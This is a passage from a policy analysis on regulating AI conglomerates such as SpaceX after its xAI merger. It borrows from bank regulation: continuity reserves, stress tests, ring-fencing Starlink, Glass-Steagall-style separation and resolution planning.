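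Merger law also gives little weight to financial fragility. The debt that came with xAI was no reason to block the deal under section 7. Financial trouble can even help a merger get approved, because the "failing firm" defense may allow an otherwise illegal merger if the company being bought would soon have collapsed and no less harmful buyer was available. This protects competition and jobs, but it can also move the weak company's debts into a healthy one.

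Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to consider whether a bank merger would increase the risk to the stability of the financial system, as well as how it would affect competition. Under a similar rule for AI companies, officials could have asked how much of xAI's debt Starlink would end up supporting. But the rule would not have covered SpaceX's later borrowing for chips, because it would have applied only to mergers.

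## Which duties of large banks would suit an AI company

Unlike merger review, which ends when officials decide on a deal, designation brings duties that last as long as a company stays on the list. For large banks and designated financial companies, most of those duties come from section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act. AI companies do not have to follow them, but a new law could require them to follow some. The rules that test whether a company can keep paying its bills would carry over fairly well, but the capital ratio, the best-known rule for banks, would not.

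### The section 165 standards

Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, the Federal Reserve must set standards for capital, liquidity, risk management, exposure to other companies and planning for failure. It must also run yearly stress tests and make publicly traded companies set up a risk committee. Section 166 adds early remediation, a series of steps a company must take as its finances worsen. A separate power to examine companies and demand reports allows close supervision.

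The Federal Reserve has tailored these standards to only one designated company outside banking, GE Capital. In July 2015 it gave GE Capital rules much like a large bank's, because GE Capital's activities and risks were similar to a large bank's (Federal Reserve 2015). The capital and liquidity rules took effect in January 2016. Stress tests, risk management and limits on dealings within the group were due in 2018, but GE Capital had lost its designation by then. No company outside banking has therefore operated under the full set, and an AI company resembles a bank much less than GE Capital did.

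### Why a capital ratio fits badly

A bank's capital absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. It also deters runs, because depositors have less reason to withdraw their money if they expect the bank to survive. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), every large bank must hold at least 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5% or more that depends on its stress test. The eight most systemically important American banks must hold a further 1% to 4.5%. JPMorgan Chase's total requirement is 11.5%.

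An AI company could meet a capital requirement in the same month it ran out of cash. Suppose it owns $100 billion of chips and data centers, has $2 billion of cash and owes $50 billion. Shareholders' money funds about half of its assets, over four times the share at JPMorgan. But if the company spends $3 billion a month more than it takes in, and nobody will lend against the chips, its cash will last about three weeks.

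Limits on debt would be more useful. With less debt, the company could more easily raise money in a bad year, and Starlink's profits would be less likely to go to lenders who had paid for chips. Section 165 already lets the Federal Reserve limit short-term debt, though it had not done so when Labonte (2023) reviewed the rules for Congress in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The law also lets the Federal Reserve replace capital ratios with equally strict controls if a company's activities make ratios inappropriate. A cash reserve could be one of those controls.

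### A continuity reserve

The main liquidity rule for banks requires them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of net withdrawals and other payments in a crisis. Depositors can withdraw their money quickly. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, lost $40 billion of deposits in one day before it failed in March 2023.

An AI company has no depositors, but it has to pay for computing, electricity and engineers every month, and its customers may need much longer than 30 days to leave. A continuity reserve would keep the critical services running while they did:

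Continuity reserve = monthly cost of the critical service × months needed to move its users

For example, take an AI developer that rents all its computing for $1.25 billion a month, the price in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. The other numbers are invented:

- Critical customers, such as hospitals and banks, use a fifth of the computing, which costs $250 million a month.
- Engineers, security and networks for those customers cost another $50 million.
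- The slowest critical customers need six months to test and approve another model.

The reserve is $300 million × 6, or $1.8 billion. That is about ten days of capital spending by SpaceX's AI unit at its third-quarter rate. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Share of computing that critical customers use | 3 months to move | 6 months to move | 12 months to move |
|---|---|---|---|
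| 10% | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 20% | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 40% | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $6.6 billion |

These figures assume that customers stop paying as soon as the company gets into trouble. If they kept paying $200 million a month, the $1.8 billion reserve could shrink to $600 million. Regulators should probably count only part of that income, because some customers would leave early and others would dispute their bills.

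A profitable service needs less extra money to keep running. Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services took in $1.75 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026 and cost about $960 million a month to run, including depreciation, which is a rough allowance for replacing satellites. If revenue fell by half and costs stayed the same, the shortfall would be about $85 million a month, or $1 billion over a year. The rest of the group taking Starlink's cash is a greater risk to its customers than the service failing to cover its own costs.

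If the developer cut the time its customers needed to move from six months to three, it could halve its reserve. It would also be tempted to exaggerate how fast they could move, so regulators would have to test its estimates.

Money alone would not always be enough. If the owner of the data centers could end the lease on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX can with Anthropic, a company with a six-month reserve might have money for computing it could no longer get. The lease would have to last at least as long as the reserve. The reserve also would not help with a software fault or a government order to switch off a model.

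### Stress tests and exposure limits

A stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital left after a hypothetical disaster. In its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) modeled a severe downturn in which 32 large banks lost nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, so on average they stayed well above the minimum.

A stress test for an AI company should check whether it would run short of cash or be unable to maintain service, as well as how much money it would lose. For SpaceX, the test could assume that Anthropic left on 90 days' notice while bond investors refused to lend. At the full contract rate, losing Anthropic's fees would turn SpaceX's third-quarter operating profit of $2.79 billion into a loss of almost $1 billion, unless it cut costs or rented the chips to someone else. The test could also assume that the Falcon rockets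 were grounded for six months and estimate how many Starlink customers would lose service.

A stress test's usefulness depends heavily on choosing the right disaster. Labonte points out that the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates would fall and stay very low, but Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble partly because they rose. An AI regulator should test several unrelated scenarios, including some that the company's own engineers propose.

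Exposure limits stop one company's failure from bringing down its lenders. A large bank may not risk more than 25% of its capital on any one outside company, or 15% between two of the most important banks. The statute counts shares and bonds as well as loans. A similar limit could restrain circular investment, in which an AI company buys shares in its own customers.

A limit on how much an AI company may sell to one customer would be less sensible. Anthropic's fees come to about 25% of SpaceX's revenue, and a strict cap might force SpaceX to leave chips idle. Requiring companies with one dominant customer to hold a larger reserve would be milder. A cap on sales to each customer also would not address dependence on a whole industry, which was one of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. A cloud company that rented equal amounts of computing to ten AI developers would meet the cap, even though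 all ten might cut back in the same month.

### Early remediation, risk committees and supervisors

Early remediation is meant to force action while a company can still recover. Section 166 first calls for limits on dividends, acquisitions and growth. If the company's condition worsens, it must raise capital, sell assets or change its managers. The Federal Reserve proposed detailed rules in 2011 but had not finished them as of Labonte's review.

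A version for AI companies could measure how many months of planned spending a company's cash would cover. Below 12 months, the company might have to stop buying back shares and ordering more chips. Below six, it might also have to raise money and stop moving cash out of its infrastructure businesses. SpaceX's mid-2026 cash would have lasted about 15 months at its third-quarter rate of capital spending, so neither set of requirements would have applied. The drawback is that lenders would also know the thresholds, and might push a company below one by refusing to lend to it when it got close.

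A bank's risk committee watches for dangers across the company. It must include a risk management expert, and the Federal Reserve's rules require an independent director to lead it. An AI conglomerate's committee would also need members who understand outages and model safety. But a committee would have limited influence at SpaceX, where Musk controls most of the votes. It would be more useful if its members could take concerns directly to a regulator.

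Supervisors can examine a company's particular risks in ways that written rules cannot. Examiners at the largest banks monitor each bank all year and compare it with its peers. The U.S. Code's *Reports by and examinations of nonbank financial companies* lets the Federal Reserve demand sworn reports on how a designated company controls its "financial, operating, and other risks". At SpaceX, examiners could ask whether Starlink had enough replacement satellites and whether the group could pay for them.

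*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would give each large AI developer a government oversight team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. It would also rotate examiners and restrict them from taking jobs at companies they had examined. Both precautions seem necessary, given how much AI companies pay.

Supervisors with access to a company may still fail to act, though. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not grasped how serious some of Silicon Valley Bank's problems were, and had not done enough to make the bank fix others. The Federal Reserve (2026) has since told examiners to concentrate on serious threats and give less priority to faults in paperwork, which would be good advice for an AI regulator too.

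### Duties that banks don't have

Some problems with AI services have no close equivalent in section 165. Other laws and voluntary promises already deal with parts of them:

| Duty | What exists already | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawing a model | Voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's 60 days for public models | A legal minimum, with more time for critical customers |
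| Maximum tolerable outage | UK rules for financial firms and their designated suppliers | Limits for AI services to hospitals, utilities and emergency services |
| Portability | EU rules that help customers switch clouds, and gatekeepers' duty to let users move their data | Help with moving custom settings, training data and tests to another AI model |
| Security of model weights | An EU duty to protect the most capable models; a California duty to publish security practices | Regular inspections against a fixed standard |
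| Incident reports | EU, California and New York rules on serious safety incidents | Reports on long outages and sudden drops in quality |
| Independent safety audits | Yearly audits of X as a large platform in the EU; mostly voluntary checks of AI models | Compulsory audits of the developer |

A notice rule would have given Windsurf's customers more than the few days they got in 2025. It would need an exception for dangerous models, because a company shouldn't have to keep a model running for six months after learning that it helps people make weapons. ARI would let officials recall a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

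A maximum tolerable outage is stricter than an ordinary promise of reliability. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time over a year can still go down for almost nine hours in a row. A hospital might manage without the service for only one hour, and Starlink's outage in July 2025 lasted about two and a half.

The limit should depend on what customers can do without the service. Shelby distinguishes three kinds of AI systems: those a firm can replace, those it can manage without for a while, perhaps by using staff or simpler software, and those with no fallback. He warns that a written fallback is useless if nobody is available to carry it out. For example, a bank may plan for its call center to take over from an AI assistant, but the plan fails if the bank has laid off most of the call center's staff. An AI company cannot prevent that by itself, so its customers would need duties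 too.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the parameters set in training, can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes other dangers that rules for individual models could miss, such as the theft of valuable research methods or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

Incident reporting is the best-established duty. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York allows 72 hours. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers promise to report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These rules mostly concern harm that a model causes, so an ordinary data center failure might not count, even if it left many more people without service.

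Audits are further from being routine. ARI notes that three states require published safety plans but do not ensure that the plans are good enough. It wants government examiners to do all the checking until there are enough competent private auditors. Developers would then pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator. No auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, because depending on a single client would give it a reason to be lenient.

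These duties should not all apply to the same companies. Notice requirements, outage limits, portability and the continuity reserve suit companies that customers would struggle to leave, while security, safety incident reports and audits suit developers of dangerous models. ARI would apply its safety rules to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A cloud company outside those rules might still need a continuity reserve.

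### What the duties would cost

Bank regulation gives some idea of the paperwork these duties would involve. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 35 large financial companies spend 774,828 hours a year on stress test and capital reports. That is about 22,000 hours each, or the work of 11 full-time employees. The estimate is the regulator's own and excludes much of the work of complying with the other standards, so the total is certainly higher.

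At an assumed $150 an hour, those reports would cost a company about $3.3 million a year. That is 0.006% of SpaceX's annualized third-quarter revenue but about 0.7% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, a share more than 100 times larger. The gap among banks is smaller. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance made up about 9% of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks they studied and about 3% at the largest, though even those banks were small by national standards.

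Fixed compliance costs can protect large companies from competition. Designation limits this problem by exempting small companies, but a company just above the threshold would have nearly as much paperwork as one ten times its size. Customers might also start demanding the same documents from every supplier, including the exempt ones.

The reserve would probably cost less than the amount set aside, because the company would still own the money. If $1.8 billion in Treasury bills earned 2.5 percentage points less than the company paid on its debt, the reserve would cost $45 million a year. A company that spends $15 billion a year on computing could afford that, but the cost could deter a smaller company from taking on hospitals as customers.

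The effect on innovation is harder to measure, and bank reports contain little about it. A notice period would tie up chips that could be training or running a newer model. Audits before release would delay new models, but that delay should be compared with current practice. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases without specifying its criteria. Clear standards might be faster, if the regulator had enough examiners to meet its deadlines.

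In *The GSIB Surcharge Is Un-American*, an opinion piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that extra capital requirements punish successful banks and that complicated rules mostly create work for compliance officers and lawyers. He also doubts that one bank's failure could bring down the economy, because its customers could go to another bank. The 2008 financial crisis counts against this last claim, and the claim would be even less convincing if applied to SpaceX's launch customers.

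His complaint about complexity is stronger. Small banks in the United States may ignore the risk-weighted rules if they meet a higher but simpler capital ratio, and Michel reports that almost 40% have chosen to do so. Many of them evidently would rather hold extra capital than do more paperwork. Regulators cut the simpler ratio from 9% to 8% in July 2026 to make it more attractive, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments*. A smaller AI company could have a similar choice, such as holding a fixed 12 months of costs in reserve instead of estimating in detail how fast each customer could leave.

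Giving companies years to comply is a riskier way to save them money. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $50 billion of assets in 2017 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It came under the large-bank rules in June 2021, but its first stress test under them was not due until June 2024, more than a year after it failed. In February 2023, the bank would have been $14 billion short under the liquidity rule as it stood before regulators relaxed it in 2019. Stricter rules might not have saved it, since customers withdrew their money faster than even the old rule assumed. But SpaceX's AI unit went from 17% to 52% of the group's revenue in six months, so trouble could easily start before a three-year transition ended.

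## Supervising, ring-fencing or splitting the group

Cash reserves and stress tests can make an AI conglomerate more resilient as a whole, but much of the danger comes from dealings between its units. Governments could supervise the whole group without changing its ownership, isolate one business within it or, most forcefully, forbid the same owner from holding both AI and infrastructure.

### Why a group can be riskier than its parts

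Suppose a parent company raises $10 billion from shareholders and invests it in subsidiary A, which invests the same $10 billion in subsidiary B. The subsidiaries report $10 billion of capital each, or $20 billion in total, but together they can absorb only $10 billion of losses, because if B loses its $10 billion, A's capital is gone as well.

A group can also promise the same cash twice. SpaceX might assure NASA that its reserves would carry the rocket business through a long grounding, and assure lenders that the same reserves backed its chip purchases. It could not keep both promises if its rockets were grounded and demand for computing fell in the same year.

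Loans and guarantees between units carry losses from one to another, so the AI unit's debts could reach Starlink. Outsiders can easily miss these loans and guarantees because a group's published accounts cancel out what its units owe one another.

Units may also share systems and staff. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Meta's data centers off from the internet, taking down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for about six hours. *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022) cites that outage as a sign of how tightly such groups are connected. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he brought in dozens of Tesla engineers to help, although Tesla had different shareholders. A crisis at Grok could pull engineers away from Starlink in the same way.

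Belonging to a group can also make a business safer, because a rich parent can rescue it. American law requires a bank's parent to be a "source of strength" for the bank, so support goes to the business that the public depends on. At SpaceX, that business is Starlink, but it supports the AI unit instead of receiving support.

### The EU's rules for financial conglomerates

The EU adopted its Financial Conglomerates Directive in 2002 for groups that combine insurance with banking or investment services. Nobody had supervised such groups as a whole until then, according to the directive's original text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would gather the directive and its amendments into one text without changing their substance.

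If the company at the top is not itself a regulated financial firm, financial businesses must make up more than 40% of the group's balance sheet. The insurance side and the banking and investment side must also both be significant. Each side qualifies if:

(its share of the group's financial assets + its share of the group's financial capital requirements) ÷ 2 > 10%

For example, an insurance business with 14% of the financial assets and 8% of the capital requirements counts as significant, because the two shares average 11%. The directive also presumes that both sides are significant if the smaller one has more than €6 billion of assets.

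SpaceX would fall far short of qualifying. It has no known insurance business, and its own cash would not help it meet the 40% test, which counts the balance sheets of financial companies in the group.

The duties are more useful to an AI regulator than the thresholds. A conglomerate must have enough capital for the whole group, with no capital counted twice. One national supervisor acts as coordinator and assesses the group's finances and structure. At least once a year, the group must report significant internal transactions to the coordinator, including guarantees and other promises of support. By default, a transaction counts as significant if it exceeds 5% of the group's capital requirements. National authorities may limit these transactions, but the directive sets no limits.

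SpaceX has no capital requirement, so a regulator would need to measure transfers against something else, possibly the continuity reserve. If Starlink's reserve were $1 billion, a 5% threshold would make SpaceX report any transfer above $50 million. Yearly reports would be too slow for a group that spends as quickly as SpaceX, so the largest transfers should require advance notice.

The directive also lets supervisors treat several financial firms as a conglomerate if one person has significant influence over them but doesn't own them through a single parent. A similar clause for AI companies would let a regulator examine dealings between Tesla and SpaceX, which have no common parent.

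### China's rules and Ant Group

China went further in September 2020. A company that controls at least two kinds of financial institution, such as a bank and an insurer, must put them under a licensed holding company once they reach a certain size. The group may have no more than three levels of companies, and the financial institutions may not own shares in their parent or in one another, which prevents one way of counting the same capital twice. Other businesses may make up no more than 15% of the holding company's assets. The central bank supervises the holding company's group, while each institution keeps its usual regulator.

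The best-known company to face these rules is Ant Group, the affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba that runs the payment app Alipay. Ant also arranged loans. According to Shi, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, it judged borrowers' creditworthiness and passed the loans to more than 100 partner banks, which bore the losses if borrowers didn't repay. In November 2020, regulators halted Ant's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start, and later told it to become a financial holding company.

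Sources quoted by Reuters (2022) said the central bank had accepted Ant's application by June 2022. A year later, regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.1 billion yuan (about $984 million) and said that most of the major problems at the large financial platforms had been solved (Shine's *Ant Group fined while financial regulators acknowledge progress in rectification*). Shi describes the restructured Ant as a financial holding company, although the central bank does not seem to have announced a final license.

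Restructuring Ant therefore took years, even for a government that could stop a record share sale almost overnight. The Chinese rules also have a gap that would matter for SpaceX. Ehrentraud and colleagues point out that the firewalls apply within the financial holding company and place few limits on dealings with the rest of a wider group. Similar rules for Starlink would need to cover its dealings with the AI unit, which are the main source of danger.

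### Separating or jointly supervising technology groups

In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Ehrentraud and colleagues asked how to regulate large technology companies that also offer payments, loans or insurance. They dismissed a ban on combining these businesses as too intrusive and compared two alternatives, "segregation" and "inclusion".

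Segregation would put the financial businesses under one holding company and restrict its dealings with the rest of the group, including loans, shared technology and customer data. This is fairly simple, and supervisors would not have to understand everything else the group does. But the separation may fail in a crisis, when lenders panic about the whole group. Sharing data and technology is also technology companies' main advantage in finance, so strict segregation might drive them out, much as a ban would.

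Inclusion would let the businesses stay connected but make the parent responsible for controlling the risks, with duties on governance, the treatment of customers and their data, and resilience. Only some groups would face group-wide capital rules, because the risks came mostly from shared data and systems rather than weak finances. The researchers considered inclusion better tailored but harder to run, and they did not firmly choose between the two approaches. *Big techs in finance*, a 2023 speech by the BIS's general manager, suggested that combining them might be best.

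The main objection to segregation is that it would ruin the business it was meant to protect. This objection is much weaker for Starlink, which can provide internet service without Grok, than for a payment app, which gains a lot from knowing what its users buy. AI conglomerates now borrow heavily to build data centers, so financial weakness also matters more for them than it did for the technology companies of 2022.

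### Supervising the whole group

Group-wide supervision of SpaceX would resemble inclusion. SpaceX would have to identify what each unit needs from the others, such as any of the AI unit's data centers that run Starlink software, and test whether Starlink could operate without that support. Units would normally charge each other market prices, so that a below-market loan from Starlink to the AI unit would show up as a subsidy. Limits on shared directors would give Starlink a few directors responsible only for it.

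This is the least disruptive option, and it would suit Alphabet or Amazon as well as SpaceX. It would also let someone judge whether a group could afford both its satellites and its chips.

The weakness of supervision is that supervisors can spot a danger and still not stop it, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. A supervisor of SpaceX would need the power to block a payment that left Starlink unable to replace its satellites, and that power would bring the regime close to ring-fencing.

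### What a ring-fence around Starlink and the rockets would do

The largest UK banking groups must keep retail banking, such as household deposits, in a separate company from investment banking. The rules apply to banks with at least £35 billion of retail deposits, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK, according to Linklaters' *HM Treasury set out plans to ease ring fencing rules for banks*. One group can own both companies, but the ring-fenced bank has its own capital and board and must treat the rest of the group much as it would an outsider.

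At SpaceX, the fence should go around the rockets and Starlink together, along with Starshield. Starlink cannot replace its satellites without rockets, so a fence around Starlink alone would leave it exposed to trouble in the launch business. Grok, X and the data centers would stay outside. The rules might look like this:

| Dealing with the AI unit | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Dividends that the parent could pass on | Allowed once the fenced company has filled its reserve and funded its replacement satellites |
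| Loans | Capped, at market rates |
| Guarantees of the AI unit's debt | Banned |
| Launches for orbital data centers | Allowed at the price outsiders pay |
| Shared engineers and software | Allowed under contracts that would survive the AI unit's bankruptcy |

Ring-fencing can protect a subsidiary when its parent goes bankrupt, as it did at the Texas utility TXU. When investors borrowed heavily to buy TXU in 2007, they and the state's regulators isolated Oncor, the subsidiary that owned the power lines. Oncor had mostly independent directors and did not guarantee the parent's debts. The parent went bankrupt in 2014 owing more than $40 billion, but Oncor stayed out of the bankruptcy and kept delivering electricity.

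However, SpaceX's ring-fenced company would be less secure than Oncor, which had steady, regulated income. In 2025, Starlink and the rocket business together spent about twice as much on capital projects as they earned in operating profit. Starlink's profits have roughly doubled since then, but the ring-fenced company might still have to borrow for expensive projects such as a new rocket.

SpaceX's existing debt would be another obstacle. Its bondholders lent to the whole company and would object to losing their claim on Starlink. SpaceX would have to repay them, win their consent or divide the debt between the two sides, so a law would need to allow time for refinancing. British banks had about five years between the ring-fencing law and the date it took effect.

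A ring-fence would also leave Musk in control of the parent. Independent directors could refuse to lend Starlink's money to the AI unit, but unless the rules also covered service decisions, he could still decide where Starlink works.

### What ring-fencing cost and achieved in Britain

No ring-fenced bank has failed since British ring-fencing took effect in January 2019, but this is only weak evidence in its favor, because banks also hold much more capital than in 2008 and no large British bank has come close to failing since 2019. The Bank of England's review of its own rules concluded that most were working satisfactorily, according to ICAEW's *To ring fence or not to ring fence*. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) found that ring-fencing still supports financial stability but should be more flexible.

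Ring-fencing has costs, but they are hard to measure. Respondents to the UK government's *Aligning the ring fencing and resolution regimes* complained of high operating costs and harm to competitiveness, and some wanted to abolish the regime. ICAEW notes that there were only 14 written responses, and the government thought they contained limited evidence. Barclays is the only ring-fenced bank to have opposed major reform, even though its large investment bank might be expected to benefit from looser rules.

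The UK government hopes that relaxing its ring-fencing rules for banks will unlock $108 billion of investment, according to *U.K. seeks to unlock $108B investment by relaxing banking ring-fencing rules* (Prickett, 2026). The figure is not a reliable measure of what ring-fencing costs, because it comes from a government promoting its own reform and some of the investment might have happened anyway.

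Some of the planned changes would also be useful in ring-fencing AI companies. According to MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*, the regulator wants to relax restrictions on ring-fenced banks sharing computer systems and other back-office functions with the rest of their groups. PwC explains that newer rules on resilience and outsourcing already address the risks of sharing, and that the banks would remain legally separate and financially independent. SpaceX could likewise let its ring-fenced and other businesses share engineers while keeping their debts separate.

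HM Treasury's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* also promises to move more of the detail from legislation into rules that the regulator can update. A ring-fence around an AI business would need this flexibility even more, because the business might double in size within a year.

In March 2023, HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank over a weekend, and the government relaxed the ring-fencing rules so that HSBC could fund it. That exception helped a sound bank take over a failing one. A government might be tempted to make a similar exception to let an AI unit use Starlink's cash and avoid a public rescue, so any power to suspend the ring-fence should have strict conditions.

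### A Glass-Steagall Act for AI

Separation would forbid common ownership altogether. The best-known precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act, four sections of a 1933 American banking law. It separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split, and its investment bankers founded Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the central provisions in 1999, after regulators and courts had weakened them for decades.

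Ramzanali wants a similar law for AI. It would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centers, chip factories, power plants or the businesses that support them, such as cloud computing and chip design. They could still rent computing from independent suppliers. He expects this to make investment more careful, because a cloud company with no stake in an AI developer would have less reason to subsidize it, and the developer would have to persuade outside investors instead.

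The proposal would break up most of the industry:

- Alphabet would sell Google Cloud and its chip and data center businesses.
- Amazon would separate its cloud from its shops, and the cloud company would give up its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Microsoft would spin off its cloud.
- Nvidia would sell its investments in AI developers.
- OpenAI would leave its data center ventures and sell its stakes in CoreWeave and the chipmaker AMD.
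- SpaceX would undo the xAI merger or give up its plan for orbital data centers.

Neither choice would make SpaceX comply with the general rule. If it kept xAI and gave up orbital data centers, it would still own both Grok and the Colossus data centers. If it undid the merger, xAI would own both and have to split again. Read literally, the rule would also cover a bank that wrote its own fraud detection software and ran its own data center.

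The rule also draws the dividing line in the wrong place to protect Starlink. SpaceX could satisfy much of the rule by selling Grok and keeping Colossus. Starlink would then still be supporting the debt for chips, because most of the AI unit's capital spending presumably goes on data centers. To protect satellite customers, a split would have to separate Starlink from the data centers as well as from the model.

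Separation would do more to limit investment loops, since Nvidia could no longer fund its own customers. But it would not necessarily prevent overbuilding. CoreWeave borrowed enough to worry its lenders without being part of an AI conglomerate. Similarly, keeping the Glass-Steagall Act might not have prevented the 2008 crisis, since Lehman was an investment bank without a large commercial bank attached and AIG was an insurer.

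Ramzanali's other precedent supports a milder remedy. In 1969 IBM, under antitrust pressure, began selling software separately from its computers, which he credits with creating the modern software industry. IBM kept both businesses. The Justice Department sued to break it up but dropped the case 13 years later.

Nevertheless, of the three options, only separation could reduce concentrated power, provided it also applied to the controlling shareholder. In an ordinary spin-off, existing shareholders receive shares in the new company, so Musk could end up with most of the votes in both. The Glass-Steagall Act also barred banks and securities firms from sharing directors and officers. A version for AI would need the same rule and a limit on how many votes one person could hold.

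### Common-carrier duties

A government worried mainly about access to rockets could leave SpaceX whole and regulate how it treats customers. It could make SpaceX a common carrier, which must serve everyone on the same terms. Congress imposed this duty on railroads in 1887 and later on telephone companies.

In Slow Boring, Yglesias's fallback proposal for SpaceX's launches follows this model. SpaceX could set its own prices, but it would have to publish them and offer them to everyone, with no special access for Musk's other companies. Yglesias would consider lifting the rules once there were three or four viable launch companies.

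Charging every buyer the same price does little to put them on equal terms if the seller owns one of them. If a launch costs SpaceX $30 million and the listed price is $70 million, a rival AI company pays $70 million. SpaceX's AI unit pays the same on paper, but $40 million of that is profit for the same shareholders, so the launch costs the group only $30 million. A ring-fence would help a little by making the payment visible, but only a limit on prices or separate ownership would remove the advantage. A duty to charge equal prices would also have to cover launch dates, since a fair price doesn't help a rival that has to wait two years for a launch.

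Ramzanali would extend nondiscrimination duties to AI models, cloud computing and chips. He would also require cloud providers to know who their customers are, which seems essential. A telephone company can safely connect almost anyone, but a data center shouldn't have to rent thousands of chips to a customer who is building cyberweapons. Common-carrier duties don't address debt, so Starlink would remain just as exposed to the AI unit's losses.

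### What integration is worth

Each remedy would give up some of the gains that companies claim from integration. The estimates below assume that the rules worked as intended:

| Remedy | Cheaper capital for AI | Joint engineering | Assured compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-wide supervision | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Ring-fence around rockets and Starlink | Mostly lost | Kept for models and data centers; by contract for rockets | Kept on the ground |
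| Ramzanali's separation | Lost | By contract | By contract |
| Common-carrier duties for launches | Kept | Kept | Kept on the ground; shared access to orbit |

Cheaper capital is the easiest gain to measure. If the AI unit paid three percentage points more on $40 billion of debt for chips, the extra interest would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 4% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Part of the saving is a real benefit, because a group with several sources of income is less likely to default. The rest exists because lenders could claim Starlink's income if the AI unit failed. Starlink's customers bear that risk without being paid for it, so it would be reasonable to give up this part of the saving to protect them.

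Joint engineering is a better argument for integration. Google designs its AI chips alongside the models that run on them, and coordinating every change through contracts would probably be slower. But separate companies can also work this way, as Anthropic has shown by helping Amazon design Amazon's chips. SpaceX's strongest case for integration is orbital data centers, which would need chips, satellites and rockets that all fit together. A ring-fence that let the group's businesses share engineers would preserve much of this joint work.

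Guaranteed access to compute matters most to a developer that would otherwise depend on a competitor. SpaceX can end Anthropic's contract at short notice, but Grok doesn't have this risk because the same group owns both Grok and the Colossus data center. Separation would put every developer in Anthropic's position unless the law also required longer notice periods. A ring-fence around the rockets and Starlink would keep Grok and Colossus together.

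## Planning for the failure of an AI conglomerate

Even a well-supervised or ring-fenced group can run out of money, and someone then has to decide which services keep running and who pays for them. Large American banks must prepare for this by writing resolution plans, also called living wills. Resolution means handling a failed firm so that its critical functions continue and its investors bear the losses. AI companies do not have to write such plans. If SpaceX failed today, it would go through ordinary bankruptcy court with only the preparations it had chosen to make.

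### How a bank plans for its own failure

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits and takes over failed banks. According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), a bank's plan must show how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without seriously harming the financial system.

The bank first identifies its critical functions, such as processing other banks' payments, and then traces what each one depends on. A payment system might belong to a London subsidiary while the engineers who run it work for a service company in New York. If the service company went bankrupt, payments could stop even though the London subsidiary was solvent. Banks have responded by cutting the number of legal entities, leaving working cash in their service companies, and writing supplier contracts that continue in bankruptcy. They also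 plan how to keep essential employees.

Next, the bank estimates how much cash each subsidiary would need during a bankruptcy. It sets triggers, which are levels of cash or capital at which the board must consider filing. The triggers have to come early because a bank that has run out of cash cannot pay for an orderly failure.

The bank then chooses a strategy, such as selling businesses, winding them down or keeping them open under new owners. Regulators review the plan, and if the bank does not fix serious faults in it, they can restrict the bank's growth or make it sell businesses.

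In May 2026 regulators reported no shortcomings in the latest resolution plans, or living wills, from the eight most important American banks (FDIC, *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters*, 2026). The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, still expected to reconsider parts of the process with the Federal Reserve (*Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*). In June the FDIC proposed cutting more than half the contents of a separate set of plans, which cover insured banks rather than whole groups (Seay, 2026). The group-wide living wills are not changing for now, according to Freshfields.

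These changes respond to the complaint that resolution plans have become long narratives about hypothetical failures. In the speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) argued for testing what a bank can do. He considers a list of key employees in a plan less useful than the ability to produce a correct one on the day the bank fails. The same would be true of an AI company, whose staff and data centers change much faster than a bank's.

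### Single point of entry

All eight banks have chosen the same strategy, single point of entry, in which only the parent company goes into bankruptcy and its subsidiaries stay open. This works because the parent does little except own the subsidiaries. Federal Reserve rules require the parent to sell long-term bonds to investors who know they may lose money, and restrict the short-term borrowing that could expose it to a run.

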